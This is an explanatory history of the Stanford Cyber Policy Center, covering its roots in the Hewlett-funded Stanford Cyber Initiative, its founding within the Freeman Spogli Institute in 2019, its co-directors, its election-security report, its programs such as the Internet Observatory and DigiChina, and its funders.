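# The Stanford Cyber Policy Center: its founding in 2019 and its history within the Freeman Spogli Institute

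## What did Stanford have before the Cyber Policy Center?

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center was a research center that studied digital technology and public policy, especially the effects of technology on democracy, security and international relations. According to its archived website, it ran from June 2019 to September 2025, and its work then continued with a broader scope at the Tech Impact and Policy Center. Its parent was the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI), though Stanford Law School described it on its *Cyber Policy Center* page as a joint initiative of FSI and the law school.

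The center grew out of the Stanford Cyber Initiative, which the university launched in November 2014 with $15 million from a private foundation. The Initiative funded research by professors across the campus. It moved into FSI in 2017.

### The parent institute

The Freeman Spogli Institute (FSI) grew out of a faculty committee that Stanford appointed in 1983 to review its work in international studies. The committee concluded that the university should lead in that field as it did in science and technology. The institute began in 1987 under Richard Lyman, a former president of Stanford. According to the institute's own history, it took its present name in 2005 after a gift from two alumni, Bradford Freeman and Ronald Spogli. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page says it has more than 150 researchers and nine research centers, on subjects ranging from food security to health policy. The two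 directors relevant here are Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a law professor who led FSI from 2013 to 2015, and Michael McFaul, a political scientist and former US ambassador to Russia, who succeeded him and stayed through 2025.

Stanford University's *Establishing and Managing Independent Laboratories, Institutes and Centers* (1982) sets the rules for institutes like FSI. Such an institute draws its faculty from more than one of the university's schools and reports to the dean of research, whereas a department reports to the dean of its school. A tenured professor must direct it. Unlike a department, it cannot admit students or confer degrees, and it can teach for credit only if a regular department also lists the course. FSI houses a master's program in international policy, for example, but the School of Humanities and Sciences grants the degree. An institute of this kind typically has no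 professorships of its own, although Stanford lets certain policy institutes appoint senior fellows.

The professors who work in a center inside FSI mostly hold their posts elsewhere, and the center has to find much of its money outside the university. In the 2008–09 financial year, FSI took in about $28 million, with 85 percent coming from endowment, foundation grants and gifts and only 10 percent from the university's general fund. Under Stanford's rules, faculty should not assume that a unit of this kind is permanent. The university reviews each one periodically and can renew it, change its charter, turn it into a department or close it.

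### Why a foundation wanted a field of cyber policy

The $15 million came from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, in neighboring Menlo Park, whose own grant program was also called the Cyber Initiative. In *A Proposed Cyber Initiative*, a March memo to the foundation's board, Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer (2014) explained the foundation's reasoning and asked for $4 million a year for five years. Larry Kramer was the foundation's president and a former dean of Stanford Law School.

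The authors saw heavy spending on security but very little thinking about policy. The US Department of Defense reportedly planned to spend $23 billion on cybersecurity between 2014 and 2019, yet many officials the authors interviewed said that few if any resources went into working out what the spending should achieve in the long run. Companies were strengthening the defenses of their own networks. Think tanks had begun to take an interest in cybersecurity, but most of their small funding for it came from companies, and the authors thought this skewed the work toward the effects of government action on industry.

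They also found that the specialists barely talked to one another and did not share a vocabulary. Government officials spoke of "cybersecurity", engineers preferred "computer security", and much of the private sector said "information security". Most interviewees could name no more than one or two people to whom they would take a hard question, and usually the same one or two. One interviewee compared the state of the subject to nuclear security before Thomas Schelling and others worked out a general theory of deterrence. (The money for the new program had in fact been supporting the foundation's nuclear security grants, which were ending that year, though the authors called the two efforts unrelated.)

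Garcia and colleagues proposed building a field, by which they meant a network of experts who knew each other, shared frameworks for analysis, independent research, and other funders willing to join in. They declined to back any particular policy, saying it was too early to know which one was right. They listed Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), part of FSI, among the possible grantees.

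In November 2014 the Hewlett Foundation added $45 million to its original $20 million, split equally among Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of California, Berkeley. It said the $65 million total was the largest private commitment to the subject so far. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) recorded that when the program began, few people, if any, were expert in both technology and policy, and there seemed to be some animosity or distrust between the two camps. The three grants were the centerpiece of the foundation's plan to produce graduates who could work in both fields, since universities, unlike think tanks, could train people.

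The universities took different approaches. MIT's Cybersecurity Policy Initiative set out to develop metrics and models of how large digital systems behave and why they fail. Its founders compared existing policy to environmental policy made without any means of measuring carbon in the atmosphere. MIT News reported that the work would be based in the university's computer science laboratory and its management school. Berkeley put its Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in the School of Information and organized it around the different futures that cybersecurity might take. Stanford's plan was the least specific. The grant record, the Hewlett Foundation's *Stanford University* (2014), lists two themes: trustworthiness and security, which covered both technical and social weaknesses, and "governance, values, and the public interest". Stanford's own announcement added a third, the unexpected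 effects of technological change over time.

### Founders and method

Cuéllar, then director of FSI, was one of the Initiative's founders, and the law professor George Triantis chaired its steering committee. The launch announcement, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Cyber Initiative tackles Internet technology concerns*, names seven other members:

| Member | Field or affiliation |
|---|---|
| Jeremy Bailenson | Communication |
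| Stephen Barley | Management science and engineering |
| Dan Boneh | Computer science and electrical engineering |
| John Mitchell | Computer science and electrical engineering |
| Ian Morris | Classics and history |
| Barbara van Schewick | Law |
| Amy Zegart | Hoover Institution and CISAC |

The group was deliberately mixed, and few of its members were security specialists. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Cybersecurity* page lists Triantis, an expert on contracts and bankruptcy, as faculty co-director of the Initiative from 2014 to 2017. Boneh, a cryptographer, stayed longest. He was a committee member in 2014, co-director of the Initiative from 2017, and later a founding co-director of the center.

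Stanford already had several groups working on the subject, including the Computer Security Lab, the law school's Center for Internet and Society, the Hoover Institution (a policy research institution on the campus) and CISAC. Hoover and FSI ran a "cyber boot camp" for congressional staff. The Initiative's job was to connect these groups and fund work that none of them would do alone. Allison Berke, its executive director, arrived in January 2015 and described the arrangement in a 2018 Stanford Daily interview, *Director of Stanford Cyber Initiative discusses ethical implications of tech research*. She called the Initiative a hub, said the vast majority of the research it funded was multidisciplinary, and encouraged researchers to write papers for policymakers or testify before committees as well as publish in journals.

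The Initiative's work extended well beyond computer security in the ordinary sense. One project that Berke described took place in a hospital where everyone wore a tracking chip in their name tag. Stations around the building detected the chips, mainly so that the hospital could follow patients from the waiting room to a procedure and find large equipment such as radiography machines. The researchers studied whether doctors, nurses or other staff were most willing to wear the tags, how staff behaved toward their managers once the managers had the data, and how they behaved toward patients whose route through the hospital an algorithm had partly set. Berke thought the project raised questions of autonomy and surveillance.

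In other projects, researchers studied governments in China and Russia that hire people to post the official view, and how Twitter and Facebook tried to control propaganda and bullying, a subject to which the center later devoted a whole program. The Initiative also ran an academic conference on the security of blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. The topic reflected Boneh's interests.

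### An early and skeptical evaluation

Two years after the launch, consultants for the Hewlett Foundation interviewed more than 30 people in universities, government, companies and the press. Their report, *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), found that all three university grants, which made up about 70 percent of the money the program had approved, had "less clear" results than several much smaller grants. Harvard's Berkman Center, for example, had used roughly half a million dollars to convene experts and produce an influential report. More than half of the interviewees doubted that academics could or would do work that policymakers needed. Every former policymaker among them had deep reservations about the usefulness of most academic writing on the subject, and several said they had no time to read it when they were in government.

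The Stanford effort that drew the warmest praise was a very inexpensive fellowship. It sent Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford technologist, to work for 18 months in the enforcement division of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator. The consultants heard it described as one of the Initiative's most important connections to government. The money evidently came from a separate $100,000 grant, which the Hewlett Foundation's *Stanford University* (2015) records as support for placing a cybersecurity expert in the federal government.

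The consultants acknowledged that their evidence was thin. Half of the grants they examined had not yet produced a written report, so they relied on confidential opinions, and they attributed some of the complaints about the $15 million grants to jealousy. A program meant to train a generation of experts was also unlikely to show results in two years. Informing Change reached a more favorable verdict by 2023, finding wide agreement among interviewees that the foundation's money had helped to increase the number of university programs in cyber policy. Some interviewees also suspected that such large early grants had discouraged other funders by making their help look unnecessary. The foundation acknowledged that its influence was hard to prove, and its staff wrote in the Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* that they had both created a wave of interest in the subject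 and ridden one.

### The move into FSI

In 2017 the Initiative moved into FSI, and McFaul, the institute's director, became co-director of the Initiative alongside Boneh. The two explained the change in a Stanford News interview, *Stanford Cyber Initiative tackles pressing issues in cybersecurity, governance and the future of work*. Boneh was pleased that the Initiative "now has a home", with much more infrastructure support than before, and welcomed McFaul's leadership. CISAC, also part of FSI, had paired a social scientist with a scientist in the same way since its founding in 1983.

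McFaul wanted fewer subjects and more money for each. The two directors settled on cybersecurity, governance and the future of work, the last prompted by disagreement over whether artificial intelligence would make people better off or put them out of work. McFaul said every project had to have an applied or policy component, and Boneh said they all crossed the boundaries between Stanford's schools. Boneh cared about policy because many technologies that would improve privacy and security go unused when companies have no incentive to adopt them, and good policy could change that incentive.

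The obstacle they described was partly about academic careers. McFaul could name the top five journals in political science, where young scholars have to publish to get ahead, but was not sure he could do the same for cyber policy. The consultants had heard in 2016 that a well-known expert at one of the three universities could not get tenure because no department there fitted the expert's work. A research fund can pay such a person for a project, but Stanford's rules normally prevent both the fund and institutes like FSI from offering a professorship.

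Teaching was easier to arrange because FSI already had a master's program. McFaul announced that it would soon offer a specialization in cyber policy, one of the first in the country, and admitted that its content was "a pretty contentious issue". FSI did create the specialization. The e-Governance Conference's *Andrew Grotto* biography lists Grotto, a former US government official, as faculty lead of a specialization in cyber policy and security within the Ford Dorsey Master's in International Policy, as the degree is now called.

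### The Initiative in 2018

By the spring of 2018 the Initiative had two faculty directors and an executive director, and it was part of FSI, as was a newer group, the Global Digital Policy Incubator. It still mainly gave out grants. The Stanford Cyber Initiative's *Cyber Initiative Research Funding*, a call for proposals with a deadline of 30 June 2018, offered up to $1.5 million, with up to three grants of $250,000 to $400,000 each and up to eight of $50,000 to $80,000 each.

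The subjects had changed again. The call was for work on policies that promote computer security, on the security of the financial system (including blockchain), and on "preserving shared norms and democracy online", which covered stolen emails, propaganda presented as journalism and attacks on election machinery. The future of work had been dropped after about a year. The rules were also looser than the directors had implied. Policy use and a team from several disciplines were two of seven criteria, and a proposal did not have to meet all seven.

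The Initiative's total research spending is less certain. Its homepage, now labeled the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Stanford Cyber Initiative Homepage*, lists 32 projects, 48 faculty researchers and $4,654,800 distributed, in an undated count. That averages about $145,000 a project and is less than a third of the original $15 million, though the count excludes salaries, conferences and teaching. The foundation's 36-month grant term ended in November 2017, but the Initiative was still offering research money well after that.

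Besides doing research, applicants for the larger grants in 2018 had to commit to building institutional capacity (for instance, by hiring researchers or fellows), raising money from other sources, and developing and teaching courses on their topic. The winners' funding was due to start on 1 October 2018, eight months before the Cyber Policy Center opened.

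## How was the center founded, and who led it?

The Cyber Policy Center opened on 6 June 2019 with a day-long public event in Encina Hall, where FSI has its offices, and a 108-page report on protecting US elections from foreign interference. Its founding co-directors were Dan Boneh, the cryptographer who had helped run the Initiative, and Nathaniel Persily, an expert on election law at Stanford Law School. McFaul remained director of FSI.

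### The launch

Boneh and Persily gave the opening remarks, according to the day's program, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Securing Our Cyber Future* (2019). The rest of the morning went to the report. McFaul spoke first, for half an hour, on what Vladimir Putin had wanted and done in the 2016 presidential election. Three short panels followed:

- Christopher Painter, who had coordinated cyber issues at the State Department, discussed how to punish governments that interfere and how to secure voting systems. With him were Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, and Andrew Grotto, who had run cybersecurity policy at the White House.
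- Persily, Stamos and Sergey Sanovich, a postdoctoral fellow at CISAC, took up foreign disinformation and political advertising. The moderator was Eli Sugarman, a program officer for the Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative.
- Larry Diamond, a scholar of democracy, spoke on transparency and international norms with Megan Metzger, a researcher at FSI, and Allison Berke. Berke still appeared as executive director of the Stanford Cyber Initiative, so the older body had not quite disappeared on the day its successor opened.

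The afternoon, titled "Agenda Setting for the Stanford Cyber Policy Center", was divided into about an hour for each of the center's four programs: the Program on Democracy and the Internet, the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, the Global Digital Policy Incubator, and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Several speakers came from outside Stanford, including Anne-Marie Slaughter, head of the think tank New America, who appeared by video, and a lawyer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Two of the afternoon's speakers soon joined the center. Renée DiResta, then a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation, became the Observatory's research manager, and Daphne Keller, then at the law school's Center for Internet and Society, became director of a program on the regulation of online platforms.

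### The report on elections

The center's first publication was *Securing American Elections* (McFaul, Kass and colleagues, 2019), a collection of eight chapters by 14 authors, which McFaul edited. The first chapter describes Russia's aims and methods, and the other seven together make 45 recommendations. The authors included a Stanford law student and Toomas Ilves, a former president of Estonia. Grotto contributed to five chapters, Stamos to four, Persily to three and Boneh to none.

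| Subject | Recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Election infrastructure | 7 | A paper record of each vote that the voter can check |
| Online political advertising | 3 | A ban on foreign governments and individuals buying advertisements to influence US elections |
| Foreign media organizations | 3 | Fuller disclosure by outlets registered as foreign agents |
| State-aligned disinformation | 12 | Norms for how the media handle stolen information |
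| Foreign involvement in campaigns | 4 | Disclosure of contacts with foreign nationals and governments |
| International norms | 9 | A senior US official responsible for election interference |
| Deterrence | 7 | A clear and credible commitment to respond to interference |

McFaul put the paper record at the top of the list. He told Stanford News, in *Ahead of the 2020 election, Stanford experts urge a concerted, national response* (2019), that there was "no greater nightmare than a computer being hacked on election day". A paper record does not prevent such an attack, but it lets officials check the machine's count. To make that check, McFaul and his coauthors wanted risk-limiting audits after every election, in which officials examine randomly sampled paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. They also wanted teams of friendly hackers to attack the systems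 beforehand, using any technical or procedural flaw that a real attacker might use.

But only seven of the recommendations dealt with voting systems and campaign security. Eighteen dealt with advertising, foreign media and disinformation, and many of those required no new law. These included requests that candidates not use stolen data and that social media companies set up a body to exchange information with the government about disinformation operations.

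In their own list of recommendations, the authors call for mandatory transparency when campaigns use foreign consultants and companies. But Stanford News and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's article about the launch, *'Securing American Elections' Report Offers a Policy Road Map* (2019), both described this recommendation as a ban.

### Why the 2016 election set the agenda

McFaul's preface begins by claiming that Russia attacked the United States in 2016. Many people then called for an independent, bipartisan commission like the 9/11 Commission, which had explained the 2001 terrorist attacks and recommended how to respond. Instead, the Justice Department appointed a special counsel, Robert Mueller, whose investigation led to 34 indictments. But Mueller's job did not include judging the Obama administration's response or proposing policy. Several congressional committees had examined parts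 of the affair, but in McFaul's view none had examined all of it.

The Stanford group wanted to fill that gap before the next presidential election, about 17 months away. McFaul's description, "a partial substitute", is more accurate than the claim in the center's article on the launch that there had been no commission "until now". A group of scholars could not compel anyone to testify and had to build on earlier investigations by others.

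The subject also suited the people FSI had gathered. McFaul, the former ambassador to Russia, had testified to the House intelligence committee on Putin's methods in March 2019. Stamos had led Facebook's internal investigation into manipulation of the 2016 election. Persily had been research director of a presidential commission on how elections are run. The Initiative had already sought research on democracy online. Stanford therefore already had some interest in the subject, and the upcoming election gave the new center a deadline and an audience in Washington.

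It also brought a political difficulty. The report described its analysis as nonpartisan, yet in the first chapter McFaul and Bronte Kass argued that Putin had wanted to discredit American democracy and had come to see helping Donald Trump as a way to do it. They had good evidence, including Putin's statement in 2018 that he had wanted Trump to win. But Trump was now president, and the report's editor had served in the Obama administration. Persily acknowledged to The Washington Post "a partisan allergy to some types of recommendations" but thought that both parties could unite around common-sense reforms. Security Today's *Stanford Scholars Set Forth 2020 Election Security Recommendations* (2019) repeated his remark.

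Persily and Stamos took the report to Washington four days after the launch. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Talking Election Security in the Nation's Capital* describes a podcast recording, a panel at the Bipartisan Policy Center and a meeting with six House members, including a Republican and a Democrat who led a working group on election security. The two men also met a Department of Homeland Security cybersecurity team that helps state and local officials protect election systems. The center did not report that anyone they met committed to a particular recommendation.

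### The co-directors, and McFaul's part

The center's founding co-directors were Boneh and Persily, according to its anniversary article, *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, 2021). The launch program, Stanford News and the center's first report also name them as co-directors. McFaul is easily mistaken for a founding co-director because he had co-directed the Stanford Cyber Initiative with Boneh, edited the center's first report, gave the first talk at its launch, and spoke for FSI in later announcements about it. But his full CV, *Vita* (McFaul, 2026), lists only two relevant posts: director of FSI from 2015 to 2025 and co-director of the Stanford Cyber Initiative from 2016 to 2019.

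The CV also dates McFaul's work on the Initiative from a year before its move into FSI. This fits the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Profile* of Boneh, according to which McFaul asked Boneh in 2016 to collaborate on the Initiative. (Boneh was already on its steering committee, so the request presumably concerned running it.)

Persily came to technology policy from election law and Boneh from cryptography. Persily had written a leading casebook on election law, and courts had appointed him to help redraw electoral districts. He also co-directed the center's program on democracy and the internet. Boneh ran Stanford's applied cryptography group and thought that policymakers often misjudged what was technically possible. For instance, they assumed that a service had to collect people's private data to help them find a friend or navigate a city, when cryptography could let it do so while learning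 very little.

### From a fund to a set of programs

The main change in 2019 was in the organization's work. The Initiative had mostly given out grants, whereas McFaul and colleagues described the center as having "four principal programs", each with its own continuing subject and one or more directors.

This contrast is an inference from the two organizations' descriptions of themselves. Neither FSI nor the center seems to have announced an end to grants, and the change was less abrupt than the new name suggests. The Global Digital Policy Incubator already existed in 2018, so the center partly brought together groups FSI already had. The conditions on the Initiative's larger 2018 grants had also pushed the winners toward building something like a standing program. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center even kept the Initiative's homepage, putting its own name and co-directors on it but leaving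 the old count of projects and grants and the abandoned subject of the future of work.

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *People* page from the years when Boneh and Persily led the center lists 39 people. Only six have a title in the center itself: the two co-directors, an international policy director, a researcher, an operations manager and an assistant. Most of the others worked for one of the programs, and 14 belonged to the Observatory alone. The co-directors therefore ran a fairly small central office, while most of the research staff worked under the program directors.

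### An executive director and an envoy

For a time the center also had an executive director, Kelly Born. According to CASE's *Kelly Born*, a biography from an association for university fundraising and communications staff, Born worked with the program leaders on new research, courses and contacts with policymakers. Born had come from the Hewlett Foundation, which had paid for the Initiative, and where Born's job was to help start a program on political polarization and American democracy. Born later returned to the foundation to direct its own Cyber Initiative, and had that title when moderating the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *The Global Spyware Crisis and How to Stop It*, a seminar that the foundation and the center organized together.

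In 2019, the Freeman Spogli Institute (FSI) appointed Marietje Schaake to the new post of international policy director. Schaake, a Dutch politician, was leaving the European Parliament after ten years and had initiated the European Union's law on net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally). FSI announced the appointment jointly with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), a university-wide institute for AI research and policy. HAI also made her its first international policy fellow.

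At the center, Schaake was to write policy recommendations for governments and industry, teach, bring foreign leaders to campus, and represent the center to governments, technology companies and nongovernmental organizations. At HAI, she was to help professors turn their research into recommendations that policymakers could use. Rob Reich, a political scientist, already held posts at both organizations. He was an associate director of HAI and co-directed the center's program on democracy and the internet with Persily and Francis Fukuyama. Schaake later became a non-resident fellow of the center and kept a fellowship at HAI.

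### The law school becomes a partner

The center began as part of FSI alone and became a joint initiative with Stanford Law School later, probably in the second half of 2021. The law school's announcement is undated, but it lists Boneh as co-director and names the same six programs as the center's June 2021 anniversary article, which still placed the center only at FSI.

The law school's dean, Jenny Martinez, wanted the partnership to give the faculty's research more practical effect and to let students study law and technology in more depth. Persily wanted to bring the law professors who worked on technology together with the center's existing staff, and to attract more students from the law school and elsewhere. Some of this had already happened informally, since Persily was a law professor and Keller had moved from another center at the law school.

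The law school's actual contribution is less clear. It promised "additional support" for teaching and research, which it linked to a need for more infrastructure that the COVID-19 pandemic had put off, but the announcement did not specify an amount of money or a number of posts. FSI also kept its role. McFaul welcomed the arrangement as a "joint venture", and he and Martinez both commented on the choice of the center's next co-director.

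### Hancock replaces Boneh

In February 2023, Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication, replaced Boneh and began leading the center with Persily. Hancock has a doctorate in psychology and uses experiments and computer analysis of people's writing to study how they deceive and trust each other through technology. He already held two posts at the center, as founding director of the Stanford Social Media Lab and faculty director of the Observatory, and he kept both. FSI also made him a senior fellow, a position Persily already held.

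In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's announcement, *Jeff Hancock Named Co-Director of the Cyber Policy Center*, Hancock said he hoped to involve more professors from across campus and was especially interested in what advances in AI and communication meant for society. The announcement came less than three months after ChatGPT's release.

The center no longer had a computer scientist as co-director. This departed from the practice of pairing a technical expert with a policy expert, which had begun under the Initiative, but it suited a center where many of the staff now studied social media. Boneh stayed on to co-direct a new program on the governance of the future web, and Persily hoped this would connect the center with Stanford's blockchain research center, which Boneh also led.

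## Which programs made up the center, and who paid for them?

The center opened in 2019 with four programs, and four more joined later. Several of these programs had started elsewhere at Stanford and moved to the center with their founders, and several had their own donors.

| Program | Leaders | Started | Joined the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Alex Stamos, with Jeff Hancock as faculty director | June 2019 | June 2019 |
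| Program on Democracy and the Internet | Nathaniel Persily, Rob Reich, Francis Fukuyama | After the 2016 election | June 2019 |
| Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance | Andrew Grotto | June 2019 | June 2019 |
| Global Digital Policy Incubator | Eileen Donahoe, Larry Diamond | October 2017 | June 2019 |
| Program on Platform Regulation | Daphne Keller | By September 2020 | By September 2020 |
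| Social Media Lab | Jeff Hancock | 2015 | By June 2021 |
| Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies | Nathaniel Persily, Florence G'sell | 2023 | 2023 |
| Polarization and Social Change Lab | Robb Willer | Unknown | After June 2021 |

### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Observatory grew out of Stamos's move from Facebook to Stanford. The Stanford Daily's *Departing from Facebook, Chief Security Officer to teach full-time at Stanford* (2018) described Stamos's plans to teach at FSI and study the spread of misinformation, partly as a fellow of the Stanford Cyber Initiative. It also cited a New York Times report that Stamos had wanted Facebook to disclose more about Russian interference and that colleagues had resisted.

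The Observatory opened on the same day as the center, with a team of three. Its staff chose the name by analogy with astronomy. In a review of its first two years, the Stanford Internet Observatory (2021) wrote that physicists and astronomers can study the universe only because they have pooled money and equipment to build very large instruments, and that researchers would likewise need new tools to study the internet, which changed constantly.

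The Observatory studied the abuse of online services, above all social media. According to Craig Newmark Philanthropies' *Stanford Internet Observatory Seeks to Detect Internet Abuse in Real Time* (2019), this included disinformation, security breaches and terrorist propaganda. Stamos complained that companies would announce the removal of 500 accounts belonging to a disinformation group without explaining what others could learn from the group's methods. The Observatory also taught trust and safety, the work of preventing harm and abuse on online services. Stamos's course on the subject, first offered in the computer science department in fall 2019, covered how people abuse consumer services and how engineers and product managers can respond.

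By the end of 2022, the Stanford Internet Observatory had 11 staff members, nearly 40 student research assistants and 356 students enrolled in its courses. It had also published 15 white papers, ten journal articles and four issues of its *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*.

One of the Observatory's main publications was *The Long Fuse*, a report on misinformation in the 2020 US election. It came from the Election Integrity Partnership, which the Observatory and other research groups set up in the summer of 2020. In its launch statement, *Announcing the EIP*, the partnership said it planned to take tips from several sources, including local election officials, and publish its analysis quickly during the campaign. The Observatory also worked on child safety. For a 2024 report on the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting online child abuse, its researchers conducted dozens of interviews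 with technology companies, law enforcement and the nonprofit that runs the system.

### The Program on Democracy and the Internet

Persily, Fukuyama and Reich started this program after the 2016 election with money from the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, which funds journalism and research on democracy. The center's predecessor, the Stanford Cyber Initiative, also supported the program, according to Stanford PACS, the university's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, which Reich helped to direct.

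The program's early agenda came from Persily's 2017 article "Can Democracy Survive the Internet?" As the Stanford Cyber Policy Center summarized it, Persily argued that the internet had sped up the decline of institutions that used to stand between politicians and voters, such as political parties and the professional press. This made it easier for populist nationalists to rise, although the internet was not the main cause.

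In 2018 the program took on the work of the Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age, an international panel whose members included four former presidents and prime ministers. Stanford PACS's *The Program on Democracy and the Internet joins Kofi Annan Foundation Commission* (2018) lists Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, as the commission's chair, and Persily, Stamos and Toomas Ilves as members. The commission paid particular attention to poorer countries, whereas the center's first report was about the United States.

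Much of the program's other work came from Persily's interests. He coedited *Social Media and Democracy* (2020), a survey of research on disinformation, hate speech, polarization and political advertising that ended with a call to give researchers more access to the platforms' data. He also co-chaired Social Science One, a project that tried to obtain such data from Facebook. But in 2021 the center chose *The Virus and the Vote* as an example of the program's recent work, and that was about running an election in a pandemic, a subject closer to election law than to internet policy.

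### Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance

Grotto's program, new in 2019, studied how digital technology affects competition between countries, and how governments and businesses manage risks such as cyberattacks and the loss of privacy. It also oversaw the cyber policy specialization in FSI's master's degree and ran short "boot camps" for congressional staff and journalists.

Its best-documented project, DigiChina, began outside Stanford. A group of specialists had started translating and explaining Chinese technology policy informally, and in 2017 the think tank New America began hosting the project. In its announcement on the day the center opened, New America (2019) said that DigiChina needed a university partner to reach its potential. The project became a joint effort of New America and Stanford, with Graham Webster as editor.

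Webster argued that DigiChina was useful because people in Washington often treated Chinese technology policy as secret, when much of it was public for anyone who could read Chinese. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's 2020 *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, he said that more than 40 people had contributed to DigiChina's publications and had produced over 80 translations and analyses of laws, regulations, speeches and other documents. Webster thought that phrases such as "AI arms race" and "decoupling" could be useful in debate, but that using them tended to prejudge what would happen.

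### The Global Digital Policy Incubator

The Incubator began at the Center on Democracy, Development, and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), another of FSI's centers. It succeeded a program on "liberation technology" that Diamond had founded there in 2009 to study how technology had helped democracy. By 2017, in CDDRL's *Hub for global digital policy launches at Stanford*, Diamond was speaking of growing challenges to human rights and security as well as new possibilities for human empowerment.

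Donahoe, its executive director, had been the first US ambassador to the United Nations Human Rights Council and then worked for Human Rights Watch. Over 500 people came to hear Hillary Clinton at the launch on 6 October 2017, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Clinton launches CDDRL's Global Digital Policy Incubator*. Earlier that day Larry Kramer, president of the Hewlett Foundation, moderated a panel that included Keller and YouTube's head of public policy.

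The Incubator was meant to help governments and companies agree on rules and norms for digital technology that respected human rights. It gave policy advice and organized conferences, including a four-day conference on activists and authoritarian governments in the Middle East. In the paper *Top Technology Policy Priorities for the New Administration*, Donahoe urged the United States to rally other countries around a democratic vision of digital society as an alternative to the authoritarian one.

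### Programs that joined later

Keller's Program on Platform Regulation continued work begun at the law school's Center for Internet and Society on "intermediary liability", or laws that make internet companies responsible for what their users do. Keller, who was a lawyer at Google until 2015, argued that such laws also regulate the users, because companies may restrict lawful speech to protect themselves. The Charles Koch Foundation's *New Stanford program will explore implications of making companies responsible* (2020) describes Keller's recent work as focusing on governments that press platforms to enforce speech restrictions the governments could not lawfully enforce themselves. One of the program's papers, *Amplification and Its Discontents*, explained why it is hard to regulate how widely platforms spread a post, as opposed to whether they carry it.

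This gave the center two different approaches to harmful content. The Observatory looked for abuse and ways to reduce it, while Keller's program studied how laws against harmful content might limit free expression.

Hancock founded the Social Media Lab in 2015, when he arrived at Stanford, and it joined the center within two years of the center's launch. It was more a psychology laboratory than a policy group, but governments used its expertise. After Australia passed a law setting a minimum age for social media, the country's online safety regulator chose the lab as its lead academic partner on the law, the center announced.

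The history of the next program is less clear. Boneh's program on the future web, announced in February 2023, was to cover technologies that no single organization controls, such as blockchains. In June, Stanford Report's *Stanford Joins International Initiative to Strengthen Democracy and Foster Responsible Technology* (2023) introduced a Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies, which would cover blockchain, generative AI and virtual reality. Persily was to direct it, and G'sell, a visiting professor from Sciences Po in Paris, was to co-lead it for the first year.

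This was probably the program announced in February, with a wider subject and different leaders. The center announced the two only four months apart, and both covered blockchain. But Stanford did not explain the connection, and the staff list in the center's *Governance of Emerging Technologies* does not include Boneh.

The Polarization and Social Change Lab, directed by the sociologist Robb Willer, was one of five programs on a late version of the center's website. It was not among the six listed in June 2021, and no announcement of its arrival seems to survive. Willer studies politics more than technology. Grossmann (2023) recounts in *How to reduce partisan animosity* that Willer tested 25 short interventions, such as videos and informational messages, meant to make Republicans and Democrats less hostile to each other. Many of them worked, and some also reduced support for antidemocratic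 practices.

### How much of the work was about AI?

AI was a fairly small part of the center's work at first. The center's 2021 review mentions AI as a subject only in its description of Grotto's program, and the titles of the six recent works it lists are about elections, Chinese data rules, activism, platform law and online conversation. The Incubator had named "artificial intelligence-based governance" as one of its four areas in 2017, but it still focused mainly on human rights online.

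The Observatory began studying AI through its work on disinformation. Its researchers studied deepfake videos and GPT-type writing tools, the technology later used in ChatGPT. A 2023 paper, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, considered how propagandists might use such tools and how to reduce the risk. DiResta wrote it with Josh Goldstein, a former Observatory fellow, and four outside coauthors. Other researchers tested whether AI-generated propaganda was as persuasive as real foreign propaganda written by people. The Observatory also worked with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, on the risk that people would use image generators to make abuse material.

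DigiChina covered Chinese law on AI. In April 2023 it published a translation of China's draft rules on generative AI, which included requirements for training data and accuracy, while the government was still taking comments. That August it held a forum on an expert proposal for a general Chinese AI law.

The Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies gave the center a group whose work included AI regulation. G'sell's report *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), published with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, examined the options for governing generative AI. According to a later article from the center, parts of Europe's data protection law, such as the right to have personal data erased, are difficult or impossible to apply to generative AI.

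The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* page, from about late 2024, lists 12 distinct publications. Five deal at least partly with AI, and the others include work on child safety, Hong Kong's cybersecurity law and vaccine misinformation in Nigeria. The list is only a selection, but it suggests that AI had become a major subject without displacing the older ones.

### The funders

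In June 2021 the Stanford Cyber Policy Center thanked 14 organizations for their support:

- **Foundations and similar donors:** the Charles Koch Foundation, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Ford Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and the Omidyar Network
- **Other nonprofits:** the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Internet Society
- **Companies:** Cognizant, which provides information technology services, and Felicis Ventures, a venture capital firm
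- **Federal agencies:** the Department of Defense, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Science Foundation (NSF)
- **Stanford units:** HAI and the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society

The list contains no large social media company, although some of the philanthropic money came from people who had grown rich on the internet. Craig Newmark founded the classified advertising site craigslist, and Pierre Omidyar founded eBay. The center did not give amounts or, in most cases, say which program each funder supported.

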